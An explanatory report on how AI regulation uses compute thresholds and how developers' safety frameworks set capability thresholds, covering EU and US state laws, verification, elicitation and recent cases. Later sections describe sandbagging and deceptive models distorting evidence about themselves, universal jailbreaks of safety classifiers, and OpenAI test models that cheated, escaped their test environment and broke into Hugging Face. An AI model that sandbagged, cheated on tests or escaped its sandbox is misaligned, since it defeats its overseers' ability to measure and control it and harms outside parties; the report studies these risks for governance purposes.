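For AI models, the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. More compute has generally produced more capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that large training runs are hard to hide and possible to measure because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts,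 because it has to reserve the chips.

### Counting the operations

For many large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND.

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because, for each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

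A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is above the EU's line of 10^25 and below California's line of 10^26.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU line? | Above the California line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
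| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens.

A developer can also calculate the total number of operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, would perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations in about 66 days.

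The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold.

### The EU's procedure for large models

Under the AI Act, developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

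The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The guidelines call for an estimate of the compute before the main training run begins, so the notice may be due before there is a model to test. The notice should state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it.

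The developer may argue in its notice that the model is an exception, for instance because it scores well behind the leading models on benchmarks. The developer must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, the developer cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because a model with safeguards still has the underlying capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

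The company with the forklift software, by contrast, can drop the stricter duties on its own judgement, without waiting for an authority to agree.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists some of the criteria, such as the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act also considers reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, according to the annex reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

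Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

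This scheme still requires some judgement. Under the guidelines, a model that can generate text and took more than 10^23 operations to train is normally "general-purpose", but not if it is competent only at a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A developer that wrongly decides its model is narrow will not send a notice.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 combines compute with revenue. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company with such a model and gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both tests, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. For example, these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers that meet only the compute test have lighter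 duties, such as publishing a high-level transparency report, according to the California State Assembly.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* quotes the law as covering any company that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company can therefore be covered before its training run has finished.

A committee added the revenue test, then set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis. Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford the duties than of whether its model is dangerous. Auditors and tax authorities already check revenue, which makes it hard to falsify. But a company with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model and still avoid most of the law. The test also lags, since a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large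 developer only in 2028.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute threshold and also reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and likewise places its main duties, including independent audits, on large frontier developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces both laws to California's example. It lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will advise lawmakers on redefining the law's scope, according to the California Legislature.

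Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A developer that plans its first run above the line, at 1.01 × 10^26 operations, could avoid the law altogether by cutting the run by about 1%, which would make its model hardly any worse. The Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold, but SB 53 gives no authority a similar power.

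### The platform that disputed its own user count

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has used a numerical trigger for several years. Every six months, platforms must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates a platform as "very large" when it reaches 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The platform must then assess its risks to society every year and pay for an independent audit, and it can face fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

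The German online fashion shop Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users when the Commission designated it in April 2023. Zalando argued that only about 31 million of them counted, a figure it had estimated from outside sellers' share of its sales. The Act's rules for platforms concern material from other people, which here meant outside sellers' offers, and Zalando sells many of its goods itself.

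In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected Zalando's challenge. It held that the Commission could count all of Zalando's visitors because the company could not tell which of them had seen outside sellers' offers. Zalando said it would appeal.

The parties in this case disputed which of the site's visitors to count, though not how many there were. Developers could raise similar questions about which computations count as training. The court's ruling gives companies a reason to keep good records, because a company that cannot separate out the relevant part of its total may have the whole total counted.

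Outsiders can challenge a company's user count more easily than its compute figure, however. Research firms estimate the traffic to popular websites, and the Commission may use any information it has when it designates a platform. Few people outside an AI company see evidence of how much compute a training run used.

### What a regulator could verify

Ansari finds that governments have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of the EU, the United States and the UK has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect undisclosed training runs. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the US campaign group ARI, makes a similar complaint about California, where enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

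Cloud companies' billing records could already provide a useful check. The 66-day run described above would appear on the bill as about 25 million chip-hours. A regulator might not know how efficiently the chips ran, but at 30% of peak speed the total would be 2.7 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% it would be 4.5 × 10^25. The total would stay below the EU threshold only if the chips ran at about 11% of peak speed or less, which a developer paying for them would be unlikely to accept.

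The bill alone does not show whether all those hours went into one model. A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies, or use its own data centre and receive no bill. Ansari rates billing records as usable now but names these coverage gaps as their main limitation.

Other methods are less ready. In cooperative settings, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on developers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can show that a large cluster is busy, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation, for example.

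Chips could count the operations they perform. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Until then, an investigator's best evidence is probably ordinary business records. A developer that reported a third of the compute it used would have to reconcile that figure with its chip purchases, electricity bills and engineering logs, and count on everyone who worked on the training run to keep quiet.

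### What the compute figure leaves out

An accurate figure can still be a poor guide to capability, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a "student" with 30 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, two trillion of them generated by the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and generating the text takes about 1.6 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts both if the text is not public, for a total of 3.4 × 10^24, or about a third of the EU threshold. The developer does not count the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model, although part of the student's ability comes from them.

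New York's legislators tried to cover this case in their June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Further training after the main run is less of a gap for the original developer, because both the EU and California count it. Under the guidelines, the developer must track the total throughout the model's life, so a model can cross the threshold months after its release. However, another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

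Neither threshold counts the compute that a model uses to answer questions. Many current models solve harder problems when they can generate long chains of reasoning or make many attempts. A customer who pays for more of this compute can get better results from the same model, but the model's legal class stays the same because its training compute has not changed.

The compute needed for a given capability also falls as developers find better methods and data. If it halves every year, then in just under two years a developer will be able to match the 3.6 × 10^25 model with less than 10^25 operations. The EU's stricter class will still include the older model by default, but not the equally capable newer one.

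Ansari reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the leading developers would go from the EU threshold to the California threshold in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. In April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

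Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and an internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the July 2026 amendment to the Act left the threshold at 10^25, according to the text from the Future of Life Institute.

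The Commission would have to raise the computing threshold regularly to keep singling out the most advanced models, as the Act's definition does. If the aim were instead to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, it would have to lower the threshold as reaching that level took less computing power.

### Why a crude number may still be better

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Compute is a weaker predictor than a good test of the model. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a company finds it much harder to argue its way out of a numerical threshold.

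In the earlier model of incentives, a vague rule lets engineers sincerely lower m, their estimate of the chance that the product belongs in the higher class. A developer whose run used 3.6 × 10^25 operations cannot reasonably doubt that it has passed the 10^25 threshold, so m is close to 100%. It can avoid the higher class only by contesting the classification before the Commission or by reporting a false figure. Reporting a false figure is riskier than defending an optimistic opinion because the developer's own records could disprove it.

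This advantage is smaller near the threshold, where the 30% margin and choices about what to count can decide whether a model crosses it. It is also smaller in California, which has no procedure for removing a harmless model above the threshold from the class or adding a dangerous one below it.

A computing threshold determines only which developers have to look for dangerous capabilities. No one can tell from a model's operation count whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Under both the EU and the California rules, the developer is the first to assess that.

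## How do AI developers' own capability thresholds activate safeguards?

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities in a model would make it strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. In most of these frameworks, the company promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists other shared features, such as conditions for halting development and plans for testing a model's full abilities.

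The developer writes the threshold, tests its own model against it and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It therefore makes all three judgements the coffee pot's maker faced, on scope, class and compliance.

### A hacking model at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the steps that follow.

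OpenAI first decides whether the framework covers the model. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and any other new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, settles doubtful cases.

OpenAI's framework has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because the risks did not fit this definition. Since then, a model's skill at political manipulation has not triggered any duty under the framework, although OpenAI's usage policies still restrict using its models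 for that purpose.

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one with "Critical" capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

OpenAI then runs automated tests, having set for each one a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask experts for a deeper study. The group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the scores alone do not settle its conclusion.

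The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but the framework does not require either to approve each release.

If OpenAI rates the hacking model High, it must protect the model against theft and safeguard it against misuse before release. It might, for example, monitor users, give access only to people it trusts, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Before using the model widely inside the company, it must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether these measures are sufficient, and leadership again decides.

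If OpenAI rates a model Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework does not list those safeguards. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate standards. Because OpenAI writes those standards, it also controls when the halt ends.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protection. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

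### How many systems are "many"?

In the cybersecurity definitions below, italics mark the words that need judgement.

| Level | The model qualifies if it can do either of these |
|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against "*reasonably hardened* targets" |
| High | Automate the discovery and exploitation of "*operationally relevant* vulnerabilities" |
| Critical | *Without human intervention*, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for "*many hardened* real-world *critical* systems" |
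| Critical | Devise and carry out "end-to-end *novel strategies*" against *hardened* targets when given only a *high-level* goal |

A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Suppose the model breaks into four of 20 well-protected programs. OpenAI can count the successes, but no test can determine whether four is "many". If an engineer had to restart the model after a crash, someone must also decide whether it acted without human intervention. Answering no to either question may let the company avoid halting development, so motivated optimism is likely to influence these judgments, whereas a compute threshold leaves much less room for it.

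There is a case for defining thresholds loosely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that AI is developing too quickly for a company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. A fixed score can also become meaningless once every new model achieves it. Relying on judgement sometimes makes a company more cautious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

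The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to remain in force in December 2026. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the company used the April 2025 definition when it first gave a model that rating, in September 2026. A revision was already under way. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had called for an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. Much of the framework dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

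OpenAI has since published parts of its newer approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections at each stage from research to release.

### Four companies' rules

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also write their own thresholds. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta describe their 2025 thresholds, which the companies may have revised since.

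| Framework | Example of a threshold | Who decides | What follows | Are outsiders consulted? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Unaided zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | If OpenAI chooses | OpenAI's leadership |
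| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | More security, monitoring and testing; a published analysis of the risks | Required in some cases | Anthropic's board, after consulting a trust |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI that helps enough with major cyberattacks to add severe harm | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security; a reasoned safety argument before general release | If the company chooses | Google DeepMind |
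| Meta, February 2025 | AI that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, for instance through an automated break-in to a well-defended company network | Senior leaders | No release at "high" risk; a stop to development at "critical" risk, unless Meta can reduce it | Experts help identify threats | Meta |

Developers also compare their models with different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays the same as technology improves. Meta asks whether its model would uniquely enable the harm, so a dangerous model could fall below Meta's threshold because a rival has already released a similar one.

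Anthropic's own assessment also helps determine when it must obtain an external review. The review is required if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold in the table. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model had not crossed it, the automatic review would not apply as well. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, could still request one.

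OpenAI's framework leaves decisions about outside testing to the company, which has recently allowed more of it. In November 2026 it began giving four organisations, including METR, access to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic keeps a public record of how it has revised its own rules. The table draws on that record, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in May, and on the policy itself.

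| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |
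| 3.1, early April 2026 | Clarified that the AI research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

Some of these changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. Anthropic lengthened the test interval after it breached the policy by finishing one round of tests three days late. It said the extra time would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. That may be true, but Anthropic was extending a deadline it had missed.

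The February 2026 rewrite changed much more. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now says it cannot unilaterally follow its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

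GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't honour. In its view, whether the rewrite improves safety depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer tell from the policy what Anthropic will do when a model crosses a threshold in a competitive market.

### How the law binds developers to their frameworks

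California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not specify the thresholds.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

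SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements. A frontier developer may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them, and a large developer may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but optimistic reading of "many hardened systems" might well fall under that exemption.

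The scheme resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no Californian agency has to approve a company's rules first.

The framework that SB 53 enforces may not be a developer's best-known one. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53, though it called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles SB 53 in separate documents.

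OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework only partly matches its Preparedness Framework. Following SB 53, the Governance Framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework's highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but omits the instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

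If OpenAI ignored that instruction, the attorney general could not simply cite a broken promise in the company's SB 53 framework. The attorney general might argue that the Preparedness Framework is part of the SB 53 framework, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. The attorney general might also argue that OpenAI had misled the public.

A precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. If a framework states that outside experts will test every new model, releasing a model without that testing is a clear breach. OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit" outside advice, so releasing a model without any would not be a breach. SB 53 therefore gives cautious company lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

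California's SB 53 also lets developers raise their own thresholds, even just as a model approaches one. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. If OpenAI changed "many" hardened systems to "most" in its threshold, for example, the state would then enforce "most". Public criticism, objections from staff and the ban on misleading statements might discourage such a change.

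The penalty may also be too small to matter much. Suppose following its framework would delay a company's launch by a month and cost it $40 million in profit. In the earlier model of incentives, C is then $40 million, while the fine for a single violation adds at most $1 million to F. Even if a violation were certain to be detected, complying would still cost the company more unless it also expected several violations, lawsuits or serious damage to its reputation.

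In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined and has to show compliance another way.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and to explain what level of risk they accept. They must not proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Signatories still choose the tiers and decide whether the risks are acceptable.

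But the EU's AI Office sees more than the public does, because signatories must give it their full framework. The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", so officials can object that a threshold is too lax even when the company has followed its own text exactly. The Commission can also enforce the AI Act's own duties, which underlie the Code, with much larger fines than California can impose.

### A scorecard for twelve frameworks

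In a study at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the published frameworks commit companies to do. They scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. The criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore has causes other than unsolved science.

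| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Independent checks were among the weakest features. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, in which staff outside the project team check whether it followed the rules. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, and often did not say clearly who could veto a decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without firmer commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a company's practices are adequate.

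They also found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, and AI companies have had much less time than airlines to develop their practices. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had also led the work that supplied its criteria. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, so a developer may test its models carefully despite a thin framework or ignore an excellent one. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

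### Why a model may be more capable than its tests suggest

Even a precise threshold works only if the developer's tests reveal what the model can do. A model's success on a test is usually good evidence of an ability, provided it had not seen the answers during training, but a failure may mean only that the testers did not find the right way to use the model.

Elicitation means finding how to get a model's best performance in a test. The same model may do much better with well-chosen instructions, more time to reason, or software that lets it run programs and correct its mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. It considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models low.

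Repeated attempts matter especially in hacking, where an attacker can check at once whether an exploit works. Suppose a model fails a task 50 times in a row. Its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, because a model with that rate would fail all 50 attempts about one time in 22. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a

1 − 0.94^100 ≈ 99.8%

chance of at least one success. An ability that the developer's test never showed could thus be almost certain to appear in use.

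Better methods can also appear after the test, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and reassesses its tests as techniques improve.

A capable model may also be able to distinguish tests from ordinary work, because test tasks often look artificial. If it has learned in training that displaying a dangerous ability leads to restrictions, it may hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then understate its ability. Developers can try to counter this by training a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks, or by assuming a higher level of ability than the test showed. OpenAI's framework provides for the second approach.

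Anthropic expects the problem to grow as AI systems do more of the research behind risk assessments. A model highly skilled at deception could then distort the evidence about itself. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers examine whether AI systems could have manipulated much of the key evidence.

Developers are already finding it harder to show that a model lacks an ability. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not crossed the AI research threshold, but admitted that such conclusions required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

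## What happened when models came near the thresholds?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each switched on stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold. During the same period, an OpenAI research model led a break-in at another company. OpenAI did not state that model's risk level in its public accounts of the incident.

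### Anthropic's precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. Its policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the policy also required ASL-3 if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" this threshold.

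Anthropic had found that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was safely below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests that stand in for weapons work, such as tasks related to acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found Opus 4 different in kind from any other model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not approach the threshold.

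When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not established whether the model could help a beginner build a weapon and was still studying the question. It noted that such judgements take longer as models approach a threshold. It had, however, ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

Anthropic described the activation as a precaution, but its own rule may have required it. A company that cannot rule out that a model needs ASL-3 has presumably not determined that the model is far below the threshold. Under a rule like this, a developer must apply the safeguards while it is still unsure.

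The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers and block harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were meant mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, and Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who found one. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One of them limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because a model's files are very large, this limit would make them slower to copy and give staff more chance to notice a theft.

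Anthropic expected the protections to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate questions. It could drop them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In the earlier model of incentives, C was probably low, so even modest doubt about Opus 4's class could justify using them. The company also wanted practice with the protections before it definitely needed them.

Anthropic adopted the stricter level early, but that same month it had reduced what the level required by dropping protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard.

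### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level. OpenAI applied the rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

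The model was the first to pass all three tests that OpenAI used to judge whether a model might be High. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. But the simulated networks lacked the defences of a well-protected target, and the model failed every challenge in one of the tests run by Irregular, an AI security company. OpenAI could have used both facts to argue for a lower rating.

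The High rating activated safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required people who often used its riskier abilities to verify their identity. These safeguards also burdened honest customers. In a deliberately difficult test, only about a quarter of the answers that the monitor flagged were risky.

The safeguards also had gaps. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because it expected to detect people who got past them.

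The public dispute was about another duty that comes with a High rating. When the company uses the model widely in-house, it must protect against harmful actions by the model itself. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection and had therefore broken California's SB 53 (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

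OpenAI replied that it had to provide this protection only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

A reasonable argument for OpenAI's reading is that a model that can hack but soon loses track of its task is less likely to sabotage its developer than one that can pursue a plan for days. OpenAI also published its interpretation, so critics could challenge it.

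But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the original text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led international rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI also treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. When its tests could not settle whether the model was High in cybersecurity, it assumed that the model was. It admitted that it also had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, but it concluded from substitute tests and expert opinion that the model lacked this capability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the disputed safeguards would have been required even on its own reading. Its existing monitoring would not have been enough,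 because it reviewed the model's actions only after the fact. OpenAI concedes in the system card that this monitoring fell short of what a formal report on internal safeguards would need.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had left out some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability. In an attempt to cheat on the test, the models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

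OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had recently released. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week late. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had entered its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. An OpenAI team had already noticed some of the models' unauthorised activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

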